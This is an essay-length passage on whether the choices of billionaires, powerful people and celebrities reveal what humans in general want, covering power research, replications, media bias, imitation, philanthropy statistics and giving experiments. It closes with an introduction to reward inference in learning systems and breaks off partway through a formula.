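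No lottery assigns power at random, so psychologists have tried to create small amounts of it in the laboratory. They usually ask some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, or give them the role of a boss. *From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) defines power as the ability to control resources, one's own and other people's, without social interference. By that definition, most rich people have at least some power.

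One view is that power frees people to act on traits they already had. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues ran five experiments on this in *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (2008). In one, participants invented product names after seeing examples they were told not to copy, and those with a sense of power copied fewer features of the examples (Medical Xpress, 2008). In another, people rated a task that most participants disliked, and the powerful were less swayed by other people's opinions of it. In a third, which involved a negotiation, the behaviour of powerful participants depended more on how much they generally cared about other people's gains and less on their opponent's reputation.

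If these results hold, they support the argument from the powerful in one respect. Erna, the polite dinner guest, might take the last apple if she had more power, and an observer would then learn that she likes apples. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, posted on an online forum, quotes the stronger claim that powerful people often ignore even firm norms about sex and compassion.

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues tested how people with different traits respond to the same power. They first measured *moral identity*, meaning how far a person's sense of self centered on qualities such as fairness and kindness. About a hundred students then wrote either about having power or about an ordinary day. Afterwards, each could take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance at a $100 prize, but the prize would disappear if the group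 took too much.

Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. So power apparently made some people greedier and others more restrained. With equal numbers of each, the average would still be about 6.5, and a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that power had no effect. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

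The rival view is that power changes people. *From power to action* describes power as having "metamorphic effects" on those who experience it, and in a lecture reported by the Kellogg School of Management (2008), Galinsky said that power transforms how people think. In his own 2008 experiments, powerful participants who made a statement they disagreed with felt they had chosen freely to make it, so the contradiction made them uncomfortable and they changed their attitudes to fit what they had said. A ruler who gives a speech for tactical reasons might come to believe it in the same way, while a clerk who has to read it aloud can tell himself he had no choice.

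Robin Hanson extends this view to wealth in his post *Rich Is Far*, which cites experiments in which reminders of large sums of money led people to think more broadly and abstractly, while reminders of spending or small sums did not. He infers that rich and powerful people think more abstractly, and that societies do too as they get richer. If he is right, someone who makes a fortune may come to care more about grand causes and less about everyday things like lunch, without having learned anything about what they wanted before.

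It is unclear how reliable these experiments are. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a different experiment on reminders of money with more than 6,000 people and found no effect. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole and colleagues (2016) tested an earlier claim by Galinsky and others that recalling power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's viewpoint, and found no sign of this across some twenty universities. A well-known study of 42 people reported that standing in a dominant pose changed hormones and increased risk-taking. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 people, participants said they felt more powerful, but the pose changed neither their hormones nor their behaviour.

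None of these replications repeated the 2008 experiments or the one with the shared pool, so both could still be right. But they used similar methods, and establishing a difference between kinds of people, such as the one DeCelles and colleagues reported, takes a larger sample than establishing a simple average, and a hundred students is not many. Even if ten minutes of writing had a reliable effect, twenty years as head of a company could have a much larger one or, once the novelty had worn off, a smaller one.

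### Becoming famous

Fame is even harder to create in a laboratory, so the best evidence on how it feels comes from people who have it. Donna Rockwell and David Giles (2009), in *Being a Celebrity*, interviewed 15 well-known Americans from fields including film, sport, business and government. The celebrities described loving and hating the attention at first, then going through something like addiction, then accepting fame, and finally adapting their lives to it. They enjoyed the money, the access and the boost to their egos, but they also lost their privacy, distrusted people's motives and kept a public self separate from the private one. Yet they were unwilling to give fame up, and one called it more addictive than any drug he had tried.

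This sounds much more like a new want than an old one that fame let people act on. A person can't crave the attention of strangers in quite the same way before she has had it. But the interviews rely on memory, and there was no comparison group of people who sought fame and failed, who may crave it just as much. Some of the celebrities may also have needed more admiration than most people before they were famous, as the narcissism studies suggest. The interviews are better evidence of how fame limits people's choices, since someone who can't trust new friends isn't fully free to choose her company.

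### Why neither view is enough

The behavior of powerful people is incomplete evidence of what humans in general want, whether power reveals existing traits or changes them. If power reveals them, a president who takes whatever he likes has shown what he was already like, while someone with a stronger sense of fairness might have taken less than before. Generalizing from the president to most people still requires assuming that his traits were typical, and people who compete for high office for thirty years are unlikely to be typical in every respect that matters.

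If power changes people, an emperor's conduct may help predict what others would do in his place, provided power would change them in the same way. But they may want something quite different today, as might a woman who would harden if she became emperor. In practice, power probably both lets a person act on wants he already had and gives him new ones, and watching him only afterwards won't show how much of his conduct comes from each.

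The best evidence would come from giving power to people by chance. Classical Athens came fairly close, since it filled most of its public offices by drawing lots among citizens who volunteered. The conduct of those officials is better evidence of what an ordinary Athenian would do with power than that of a tyrant who had fought for it. But they usually served for only a year and faced a public audit at the end, so they were never free to do as they pleased.

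## Does the public see typical rich lives, and does it copy what it sees?

People who infer human desires from the lives of the rich know those lives mainly from news, gossip and advertising, which leave out most rich people and most of the daily lives of those they do cover. The people making the inference may also have picked up some of their own desires from the same coverage.

### Who gets into the news

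The 2026 *Forbes* list has 3,428 billionaires, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List* (2026). Most people could probably name fewer than twenty of them, which is less than 0.6% of the list.

Very rich people aren't always well known. In February 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 American adults about the country's richest people. More than 60% had never heard of Larry Page, Sergey Brin or Larry Ellison, according to the chart website Voronoi. A year later, Page and Brin were the second and third richest people in the world and Ellison was the sixth (Scripps News, 2026). In an earlier survey of 10,000 people in ten countries, more than half could not name a single chief executive (Fortune, 2016). People who recognise a rich person's name may still know little about how that person lives.

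The few rich people the public hears about are unlikely to be typical. Alberto Mingardi, writing for Econlib in 2014, remarked that "the weirder a celebrity acts, the more news coverage she gets". He was discussing the heiress Tamara Ecclestone, whose spending had led one website to complain about rich people who concentrate on motorised shoe racks. Mingardi gives no data, but the reason seems plain. Readers like surprises, and common behaviour rarely surprises them. He also doubts that today's rich are any less moderate than their predecessors, who in his view kept their secrets better.

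News coverage that favours unusual people can badly distort the public's picture of the rich. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of billionaires live flamboyantly and that each of them is twenty times as likely to appear in the news as a quiet one. Flamboyant billionaires would then make up just over half of those in the news (0.05 × 20 = 1, against 0.95 for the rest). The distortion doesn't always favour extravagance. Warren Buffett's modest house in Omaha is famous because people expect a billionaire to live somewhere grander.

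Celebrities also get paid for some of the tastes they display. *Celebrities and Medicine* (Viale, 2014) describes advertisements in which the politician Bob Dole discussed erectile dysfunction and the actress Sally Field discussed bone health. When an actor wears a watch because its maker pays him to, he reveals only that he prefers that watch with a fee to another watch without one, and other people don't have that choice. Viewers can allow for the fee when they watch an advertisement, but not when they see a photograph of the actor at a restaurant and don't know he is being paid to wear the watch.

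### Why surveys don't correct the picture

Instead of relying on newspapers, a researcher could pick rich people at random and ask them how they live, but most of them refuse. The US Survey of Consumer Finances, probably the most thorough survey of American household wealth, gets answers from about 70% of the households in its ordinary random sample. It also draws a special sample of affluent households from tax records, in which about half of the least wealthy group take part but only 10% to 12% of the wealthiest. In 2007, the median participant in the wealthiest group had about $300 million. Italian researchers who used a bank's records to find rich households in 1998 got response rates of 26% in the lowest wealth group and 9% in the highest.

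A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the very rich love company and half want to be left alone, and 15% of the sociable half answer a survey but only 5% of the private half do. The overall response rate would be 10%, and three-quarters of the respondents would be sociable. A researcher would conclude that wealth makes people outgoing, or that most people would be outgoing if they could afford it.

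Tax records help with part of this problem by showing how the households that refused differ from those that answered. In the American survey, people with more income from capital are less likely to respond, while older people and those who give more to charity are more likely to. Statisticians can give extra weight to respondents who resemble the people who refused. But they can't use tax returns to adjust for a wish to be left alone, because the returns don't record it. The American survey also deliberately leaves out everyone on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, the people most often mentioned in arguments about human desire.

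### Two theories of copying

Suppose a film star who could live anywhere buys a farmhouse with a kitchen garden, and five years later most people say they would like one too. If they want kitchen gardens because they saw hers, their agreement with her is no evidence of a shared human nature. If she had bought a penthouse, they might now want penthouses. Copying is less of a problem for forecasts such as Hayek's, since the purchases of the rich can predict what others will buy even if the others are only imitating them.

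The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argue in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that people evolved to seek out and copy the most successful members of their group. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) explains the theory using hunting. A young hunter would do well to copy the best hunter, but catches depend partly on luck, so he can't easily tell who that is. He can see whom other people watch and defer to, so he copies that man. He also can't tell which of the man's habits or tools make him successful. It could be his bow, his tracking or how well he sleeps, so the young hunter copies all of them, and perhaps a useless magic charm as well. If people still learn this way, they may copy a singer's diet as well as her singing.

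Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) distinguish copying people who attract attention from copying people who have symbols of success, such as wealth or, in some societies, unusually large yams. The distinction matters here because the rich and the famous are often different people. A reality star with modest savings can attract attention, while few people see the wealth of an obscure billionaire.

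People are selective about copying the prestigious. In *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021), 397 people played a quiz on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects, and could copy someone else's answer instead of giving their own. When they could see how often others had copied each player, they overwhelmingly preferred to use figures from the same topic. But when they had to choose between a player's popularity on a different topic and a random identity number, they favoured popularity. Fame in one field may therefore have some influence on whom people copy in another when they have little other information. The wider evidence is mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that anthropologists' accounts of other societies contain little sign of people preferring to copy the prestigious, although earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it.

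The quiz players all wanted points already, and they copied other people's answers to get them. The French critic René Girard thought that people copy other people's desires. In *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel*, first published in 1961, he describes desire as a triangle of a person, a thing and a model whose desire for the thing makes the person want it too. Don Quixote wants to be a wandering knight because Amadis of Gaul, the hero of his favourite romances, was one. Amadis is too remote to compete with him. But when the model is a neighbour or a colleague, both may want the same house or job, and the imitator becomes a rival.

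The theories differ over what should happen when the copied thing turns out to be useless. If Henrich and Gil-White are right, a woman who takes up a star's diet to become healthier should give it up once she can see that it doesn't work. If Girard is right, she may keep wanting to follow it until the star gives it up.

An observer can learn more about human desires from the kind of copying Henrich and Gil-White describe than from the kind Girard describes, because the star and her followers may at least share the goal of being healthy. On Girard's view, the star probably copied her desire from someone else, and tracing it back might never lead to a person who wanted the thing without copying anyone. But Girard relied mainly on novels. He also exempted bodily needs such as hunger, so his theory applies better to luxuries such as yachts than to food.

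### Angelina Jolie's announcement

On 14 May 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had a mutation in the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and that she had had both breasts removed as a precaution. Desai and Jena (2016) used insurance claims from more than 9.5 million American women aged 18 to 64 to see whether others followed her in getting tested. BRCA tests rose from 0.71 a day per 100,000 women in the 15 business days before the article to 1.13 in the 15 business days after it. Over the same weeks of 2012, the rate fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Subtracting the 2012 change from the 2013 change gives an increase of 0.45 tests a day per 100,000 women, or 64%.

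The timing makes it hard to attribute the May jump in testing to anything but Jolie's article. In discussing a large rise in testing during 2013, ecancer also mentions the US Supreme Court's decision that year to strike down the patent on BRCA testing. The court ruled on 13 June, after the 15 days were over, so its decision can explain the rise later in the year but not the jump in May.

Jolie's influence on testing was large in relative terms, but it amounted to only about 640 extra tests among those 9.5 million women, so nearly everyone who heard her news did not get tested in the following three weeks. Monthly mastectomy rates stayed stable, Medicine Matters reports, and among women who had the test, the share who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%. Desai and Jena infer that the extra tests probably found few new mutations.

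This looks more like Henrich and Gil-White's kind of copying than Girard's. The women presumably wanted to avoid cancer before they had heard of Jolie's mutation, and they learned of a way to do it from her article. Hardly anyone would want a mastectomy merely because a film star had one, so this case doesn't rule out Girard's kind of copying for other things, and a handbag would be a better test of it.

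### Do households keep up with the rich around them?

In *Trickle-Down Consumption*, Bertrand and Morse (2016) used nearly thirty years of American survey data to compare household spending across states and years with higher and lower top incomes. The rich here were people around the 80th or 90th percentile in their state, far below billionaires. Where top incomes were higher, households that were not rich spent a larger share of their income. They also devoted more of their budgets to goods that other people can see, as one would expect if they were trying to keep up. Bertrand and Morse argue that rising local prices and expectations of higher future income can't fully explain this.

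It is still difficult to show that one group is copying another. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called this the *reflection problem*, comparing it to seeing a person and his mirror image move together and trying to work out which one causes the other to move. Suppose that rich and middle-income families in one city both buy many large cars. The middle-income families may be imitating the rich. Both groups may face the same circumstances, such as cheap petrol and bad roads. Or the city may have attracted people who already liked large cars.

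A group's average spending, however carefully measured, can't by itself show whether people copy each other. If the average household in a town spends $50,000 a year, each household might spend that amount whatever its neighbours do. Alternatively, each might spend $25,000 plus half of whatever the average household spends. The average would still be $50,000, because 25,000 + 0.5 × 50,000 = 50,000.

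Separating these explanations requires something that changes what the rich do without directly affecting anyone else. *Do Expenditure Cascades Exist?* (Park, 2024) uses the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts under President George W. Bush, which favoured households in the upper tax brackets. Those households then spent roughly $900 more per quarter than they otherwise would have. If others copied them, spending by households in the lowest bracket should have risen most in states with many high-bracket households.

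Park found no evidence that lower-bracket households copied the spending of high-bracket households in their state. Each extra percentage point of high-bracket households in a state was associated with about $150 more spending per quarter by lower-bracket households, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It fell to about $12, give or take $100, once Park adjusted for changes in the states, such as house prices and unemployment. Conditions that affected both groups therefore probably explain some of the apparent imitation.

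Bertrand and Morse could still be right, because $900 was only about 4% of what the richer households spent, and their neighbours may not have noticed it. Over the decades that Bertrand and Morse studied, top incomes rose much further above other incomes. Neither study provides much evidence about national celebrities, since people in every state see the same film stars.

Another way to detect copying is to compare spending that others can see with spending they can't, because people can't imitate what they don't see. Park cites British research in which poorer households spent more on eating out where richer households did, but not more on food at home. A general love of food would probably have raised both. Researchers could also record what people want before a celebrity makes a choice public, or study people who have never come across the celebrity.

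One could also compare what the public wants with what famous and obscure billionaires want. If the public's wants resembled only those of the famous group, copying would be a likely explanation, although some people may become famous because they share popular tastes. If the public's wants resembled those of both groups, shared tastes would be a more plausible explanation. The comparison could be difficult to make because obscure billionaires may be the least willing to answer questions.

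## What does the giving of billionaires show about human altruism?

Researchers can estimate how much billionaires as a group give to charity, even though obscure billionaires may refuse to answer questions about what they want. Some writers judge human altruism by this total. Several of them expect artificial intelligence to make people enormously rich, and want to know how much of that wealth would go to anyone besides its owners.

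### Would very rich people stay selfish?

In February 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that if engineers learn to make AI do what people want, people will mostly use it to satisfy the selfish preferences they already have. He meant their revealed preferences, "such as what they spend their income on", rather than their moral opinions. He wrote that people might conclude after long reflection that eating meat is wrong, but they are under little pressure to reflect, and meanwhile they buy meat.

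Household budgets seem to support Barnett. In 2019, American households put only about 3% of their spending into gifts and charity, and even that included some money for relatives living elsewhere. Barnett counts spending on family and friends as selfish, so by his definition a father who goes without holidays to pay for his daughter's degree is being selfish. Another forum user disputed this definition.

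Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that very rich people would be "primarily selfish". When Barnett asked for evidence, Greenblatt cited billionaires' behaviour, which he thought "maybe indicates more like 10% of income spent on altruism". Barnett replied that people who are 90% selfish are primarily selfish. Greenblatt accepted this, but thought that 10% of a huge fortune could do a lot of good.

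They also disagreed about the other 90%. Barnett argued that selfish spending can do more harm than a small amount of altruism can repair, as when people pay for factory farms and then spend a little to reduce the suffering in them. Greenblatt expected such side effects to matter less as technology improves, since the cheapest way to make meat would probably not involve animals that can suffer. He also thought that when a rich person buys a large boat, the purchase does little good or harm compared with what the same money could do in charity. Neither discussed the 10% at length, although much of Greenblatt's optimism depended on something like it.

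### Why wealth might make people more generous

In theory, people should give away a larger share of their money as they get richer. A person's first house improves her life more than her fifth, so each extra dollar she spends on herself does less for her. The satisfaction she gets from each extra dollar she gives away falls much more slowly, because there are always more people to help. Once she is rich enough, giving away the next dollar should therefore satisfy her more than spending it on herself.

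Suppose that each time a woman doubles her spending on herself, the next dollar she spends that way is worth half as much to her. A dollar given to charity is always worth the same to her, however much she has given. If the two are equally valuable when she spends $1 million a year on herself, then:

1. On an income of $50,000, she gives nothing.
2. On $2 million, she spends $1 million on herself and gives away half.
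3. On $100 million, she still spends $1 million on herself and gives away 99%.

A man who cared only a tenth as much about charity would spend $10 million on himself before giving, but on an income of $100 million he would still give away 90%. So if this model is right, even weakly altruistic people would give away most of a very large income.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare billionaires' giving with the income from their wealth in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion and assume it earns 5% a year after inflation, or $800 billion. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year, around 6% of that income. In a forum post summarising the essay, MacAskill writes that billionaires give barely a greater fraction of their wealth than the middle class does.

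MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that billionaires' giving "weakly suggests" that vastly greater wealth won't raise the altruistic share much. They agree that some wants are satisfied sooner than others, and that people with astronomical fortunes will spend most of them on the wants that are satisfied most slowly. But those wants could be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. The wish for positional goods, such as the largest art collection, has no natural limit either.

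Nobody can buy a thousand years of bliss yet, so billionaires' giving doesn't show what people would choose if they could. But the limits on what money can buy today should make billionaires more generous, because many of them will die within a few decades and have far more than they could use before then.

Billionaires keep most of the other 94% invested, often in companies they run. There were about 3,000 billionaires in 2025, so the remaining $750 billion comes to $250 million each, and hardly anyone spends that much on houses, staff and travel every year. If the average billionaire spent $20 million a year on living, for example, the group would spend $60 billion on itself and $50 billion on charity. Giving would then make up 45% of their total spending.

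The puzzle is therefore why billionaires keep so much money that they neither spend nor give away. Some founders may keep their shares because selling them to fund a charity would mean giving up votes in their companies, and perhaps control. Others may be saving for their children, enjoying their place on the rich list, or planning to give later. Some of these reasons are selfish, but none shows that billionaires would rather buy themselves more luxuries than help strangers.

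### Two different figures of 6%

*Forbes* produced a similar number by another method. It counted more than $250 billion in lifetime gifts from the people on its 2023 list of the 400 richest Americans, less than 6% of their combined net worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse divided one year's giving by one year's assumed income, so the match at about 6% is largely a coincidence. A woman with a new fortune of $10 billion who gave away her entire first-year income of $500 million would have given 100% of her income but only 5% of her wealth.

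Both figures fall when share prices rise, even if nobody gives less. *Forbes* put the combined wealth of its 2025 list of the 400 richest Americans at $6.6 trillion. $250 billion is less than 4% of that sum, and the people on the list would need to have given nearly $400 billion to reach 6%. If the world's billionaires now own $20 trillion rather than $16 trillion, a 5% return is $1 trillion, and gifts of $50 billion are 5% of it. A higher assumed return also lowers the second figure. At 10%, billionaires with $16 trillion would be giving only 3% of their income.

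How generous the most famous donors look depends on how their giving is measured. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why billionaire philanthropy might not be as generous as you think* reports that MacKenzie Scott has given away more than $17 billion and has $35.3 billion left, and describes her gifts as almost half of her wealth. But the total should include the money she gave away as well as the money she kept, so a better estimate is 17 ÷ (17 + 35.3), or about a third. By the same method, Warren Buffett has given away 29%, with about $60 billion given and $146.4 billion left.

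This probably understates Buffett's giving, because the shares he gave away later rose in value. *Money stuff on charity adjusted billionaire rankings*, a forum post that quotes a Bloomberg newsletter, reports an estimate that he would have almost $400 billion if he had kept them all. By that estimate, he has given away roughly 60% of what he could have had. The newsletter's author suggests half-seriously that rich lists should count money people have given away, since some billionaires care about their rank. Billionaires who gave more because of such a list would be doing so without caring any more about other people.

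Tax benefits also reduce what a gift costs the donor. Fortune (2020) puts them at up to 70% of the gift for donations to private foundations and similar funds in the United States. If every donor received that much, gifts of $50 billion would cost them $15 billion, or about 2% of the assumed income. The real cost must be higher, because many billionaires live elsewhere or get smaller deductions.

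Billionaires also differ widely in how much they give, which an average doesn't show. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Rob Walton, an heir to the Walmart fortune, has given away less than 1% of his wealth. Chuck Feeney, who made billions from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion and kept about $2 million. Billionaires therefore have no single attitude to giving that other people could be expected to share. An average can also leave out the most generous, since a survey of current billionaires would have missed Feeney once he had given away his fortune.

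This selection effect makes current billionaires look less altruistic than the full group of people who have ever had a billion dollars. Self-made billionaires may also have wanted money more than most people do, in which case their giving would understate what typical people would give from the same fortune. Both problems are reasons to treat 6% as a low estimate for people in general, though neither proves that typical people would be generous.

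### Giving at death

Many billionaires plan to give most of their money away later. Those who sign the Giving Pledge promise more than half of their wealth to charity, either during their lives or in their wills, and Buffett has promised 99%. Even if everyone who signed kept the pledge, the share of their wealth they give in most years might be far below half.

The Giving Pledge is a stated preference and is not legally enforceable. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, reported in 2025 that only eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had given away at least half of their wealth. Signatories are also probably more generous than other billionaires, or more concerned about looking generous. Fortune complained that billionaires had added over $400 billion to their wealth in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic while barely increasing their gifts. A few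 months is a short time to judge people who plan to give over decades, but a promise to give eventually is easy to make when they can keep postponing the gifts.

Giving at death is weaker evidence of altruism than giving in middle age, because the donor can no longer spend the money on himself. But he could have left it to his children, so a large charitable bequest shows that he preferred helping strangers to making his heirs richer. That preference may be weak, because if each of his children already has $100 million, he may think more money would do them little good.

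Waiting can also be a sensible way to help. A donor who expects her investments to grow faster than the cost of doing good could achieve more by giving in thirty years than by giving now. Her yearly giving would be zero until then, and anyone who judged her by it would wrongly conclude that she didn't care about other people.

### People who would give if others did

In *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor explain another reason why people may give little even when concern is widespread. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty. Each person benefits, by her own standards, from whatever anybody contributes. But a donor who acts alone pays the whole cost of her gift and doesn't lead anyone else to give.

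Their example has a million people, each of whom owns a distant galaxy. An owner can use it for a private good, such as simulations of herself, or for a shared good that everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own private good 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and places no value on other people's private goods. If a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person, the results are:

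1. If everyone chooses the private good, each person gets 1,000.
2. If one person alone switches to the shared good, she gets 1 and loses 1,000.
3. If everyone switches, each person gets 1,000,000, because there are a million galaxies of something she values at 1.
4. If everyone switches except one person, that person gets 999,999 from the others and 1,000 from her own galaxy, or 1,000,999 in total.

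Everybody is a thousand times better off in the third case than in the first. But each person does slightly better still by letting the others pay, so without an agreement, everyone spends everything on themselves. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*.

An observer who saw only the first case would conclude that these people had no altruism at all. Yet the same people, with exactly the same preferences, would give away everything under a binding agreement, because the agreement would let them choose that everyone gives. No individual acting alone has that option, including a billionaire deciding whether to write a cheque.

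The economist Milton Friedman noticed this problem long ago, and Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020) gives a version closer to the situation of today's rich. In its example, a kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants, and each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. Extra money matters less the more a person has, so a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together, so he cares a million times less about any single peasant than about himself.

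A noble values the good his dollar would do a peasant at only a hundredth of what the dollar is worth to him (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000), so he keeps it. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble costs him the same dollar but gives the peasants $1,000, which he values at ten times what he paid. The same noble will therefore vote for higher taxes on himself but not give to charity. The technology entrepreneurs who told Broockman and colleagues that they supported higher taxes on people like themselves might be in this position, although many of the rich Chicagoans apparently were not.

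How far this excuses billionaires depends on how many people they could get to join an agreement. In the galaxy example, an agreement is worth joining only if more than 1,000 people take part. The world has about 3,400 billionaires, so an agreement among them alone would attract only those who valued their private goods less than about 3,400 times as much as the shared good. Those who cared less about the shared good would need millions of other people to join as well.

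Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think that governments are the most reliable way to solve the problem, because they can tax people who would rather not pay. Voluntary agreements are harder, because one that needs every signature fails if a single person refuses, and one that needs only 90% tempts each person to hold out and hope that enough others sign. Social pressure seems to work best in groups of hundreds or perhaps thousands, which is about the number of billionaires. The Giving Pledge is partly meant to create such pressure. Its modest results suggest either that the pressure is weak or that many billionaires don't care much about the shared good.

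A simpler explanation of present behaviour, which Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge, is that people may just devote a fixed share of their money to altruism, whatever it achieves. They point out that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others rarely give more as a result. A man who always gives 6% would still give 6% if an agreement made each of his dollars bring in a million others. His low giving now would be good evidence of the share he will give when he is richer, and better coordination wouldn't change that share.

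The three models make different predictions:

| Model | If a person gets much richer | If others agree to give too |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish wants fill up first | Gives a larger share | May give a larger share |
| Moral public goods, as in the example with galaxies | Gives the same share | May switch from giving nothing to giving everything |
| Fixed share | Gives the same share | Gives the same share |

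The total that billionaires give each year is evidence against a strong version of the first model, at least for giving during their lifetimes. It can't distinguish between the other two models, because it includes no case in which the same billionaires had to choose whether everyone like them would give.

### Are richer people less generous in experiments?

Experiments can compare how richer and poorer people behave when they face the same choice, and the best-known ones made the rich look bad. In *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, Piff and colleagues (2012) watched a junction in California and found that about 30% of drivers in the most prestigious cars cut off other vehicles, compared with fewer than 10% in the least prestigious. In a laboratory study, they asked people to compare themselves with those at the top or the bottom of society. People who compared themselves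 with the bottom, and so felt higher in rank, took more sweets that were meant for children.

Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023) repeated the study at the junction, and a similar one at a pedestrian crossing, with larger samples. They found no evidence that drivers of expensive cars behaved worse. Even if the original result had been replicated, it would have been little evidence about altruism with money, since a person can drive rudely and give generously. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) studied giving more directly, in large surveys from several countries, and found that people of higher social class were, if anything, more likely to donate and to volunteer.

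James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) tested honesty towards a stranger without telling people they were in an experiment. They delivered letters to the wrong homes in a Dutch city, in envelopes whose contents were visible. Some contained cash, and others a payment card that was worthless to anyone but the addressee. Households in expensive homes returned the letters much more often than households in cheap ones.

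This may not mean that the rich cared more about the addressee. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers estimated that the difference disappeared once they accounted for the strain of poverty and for how much more a poor household needs the money. A mother who is worrying about the rent may forget to post a letter, or may need the €20 inside it. Her conduct would then understate her concern for others, as the argument from the rich assumes. But this evidence is about the difference between hardship and comfort, so it gives no reason to expect people to become even more considerate as their wealth grows from a million to a billion.

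The closest evidence on the very rich comes from *Giving behavior of millionaires* (Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy, 2015), which tested more than 600 Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank. Some received €100 and could share as much of it as they liked with a person on a low income. They gave away about 71% on average, whereas people in such experiments typically give around 28%. When the poorer person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, millionaires offered slightly less, so fear of rejection can't explain their generosity.

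€100 matters much less to a millionaire than to a student. It is at most 0.01% of a millionaire's savings, and she can give it away without noticing. The experiment shows that many rich people will help a poorer person when they are presented with the choice and it costs them almost nothing. Giving away 71% of a fortune would be much harder for a billionaire. Still, if wealth or the pursuit of it usually destroyed people's concern for others, we would expect more of the millionaires to have kept the money.

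*The distributional preferences of an elite*, by Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2015), examines whether people care more about efficiency or equality when they give. The researchers asked students at Yale Law School and a broad sample of Americans to divide money between themselves and someone else. They varied the cost of giving, so that a dollar given up produced anywhere from much less than a dollar to several dollars for the other person. People who care mainly about efficiency spend more on giving when it is cheap, because this increases the total the two people receive. People who care mainly about equality spend more when it is expensive, because the other person would otherwise end up far behind.

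About 80% of the Yale students leaned towards efficiency, compared with about half of the wider sample, and the students were also more selfish. Most of them were not yet rich, so their future wealth can't explain the difference, though many came from privileged families. If billionaires resemble them, someone who inferred human values from billionaires' gifts would probably underestimate how much most people care about equality.

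In the fixed-share model, a person spends the same share on others whatever giving costs, which would place them exactly between the experiment's two types. Roughly half of the wider sample leaned toward each type, so the average could look like a fixed share even if hardly anyone gave a fixed share. The sums were small, and people may respond differently to the price of giving when they divide a fortune.

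### Giving people $10,000

Dwyer, Brady and colleagues (2023) tested what ordinary people do with a large sum of money, which none of these experiments did. For *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, they used money from two anonymous donors to give $10,000 each to 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, who had three months to spend it. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity.

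The researchers expected people to be more generous when others were watching, so they asked half of the recipients to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. Both groups were about equally generous. Concern for reputation therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the giving, although all the recipients knew the researchers would see their spending.

By Barnett's definition, much of the $6,400 in giving was selfish because it went to family and friends. Recipients gave about 17% of the windfall to charity, which is closer to the kind of giving he and Greenblatt were arguing about. That is nearly three times the share of income that billionaires give, which is some evidence that typical people are more generous than billionaires' giving suggests. Because the money was a windfall, the recipients' generosity can't be a by-product of whatever makes people rich.

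But the comparison favors the recipients. They had volunteered through Twitter and had just received a gift of $10,000 from strangers, which may have made them want to pass some of it on. They also knew that the money would not come every year. A person who gives away $1,700 of a single windfall might not give 17% of her salary every year.

The recipients also had to spend the money within three months, so they couldn't keep it, whereas billionaires keep most of their money. A fair comparison would require billionaires to spend a year's income by the same deadline and measure how much of it went to strangers.

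## What goes wrong when a learning system mistakes people's options for their desires?

Anyone who compared billionaires' giving with that of the people who received $10,000 would misjudge how generous each group is if they overlooked the three-month deadline. Computer programs that infer what people want from their behaviour can make similar mistakes. A program may treat options people never had as ones they turned down, or its data may come from people whose options depended on what they already wanted.

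### How reward inference works

Programs of this kind use *reward inference*, which estimates the numerical goal, or reward, that best explains people's choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of behaviour, such as telling a robot to avoid a rug, guiding its arm or switching it off, can be interpreted as choosing one action when others were possible. Even a tidy row of shoes by the front door is evidence of what people want, since somebody made the effort to line them up.

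The inference has four steps:

1. List the options the person could have chosen. This is the choice set, *C*.
2. Take a hypothesis about how much the person values each option. Write *v(c)* for the value of option *c*.
3. Work out how likely she was to choose as she did, if that hypothesis is true.
4. Do the same for other hypotheses, and raise the probability of those that made her choice likely.

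The third step needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is:

P(*c* | *C*) = exp(*b* × *v(c)*) ÷ Σ exp(*b* × *v(c′)*)

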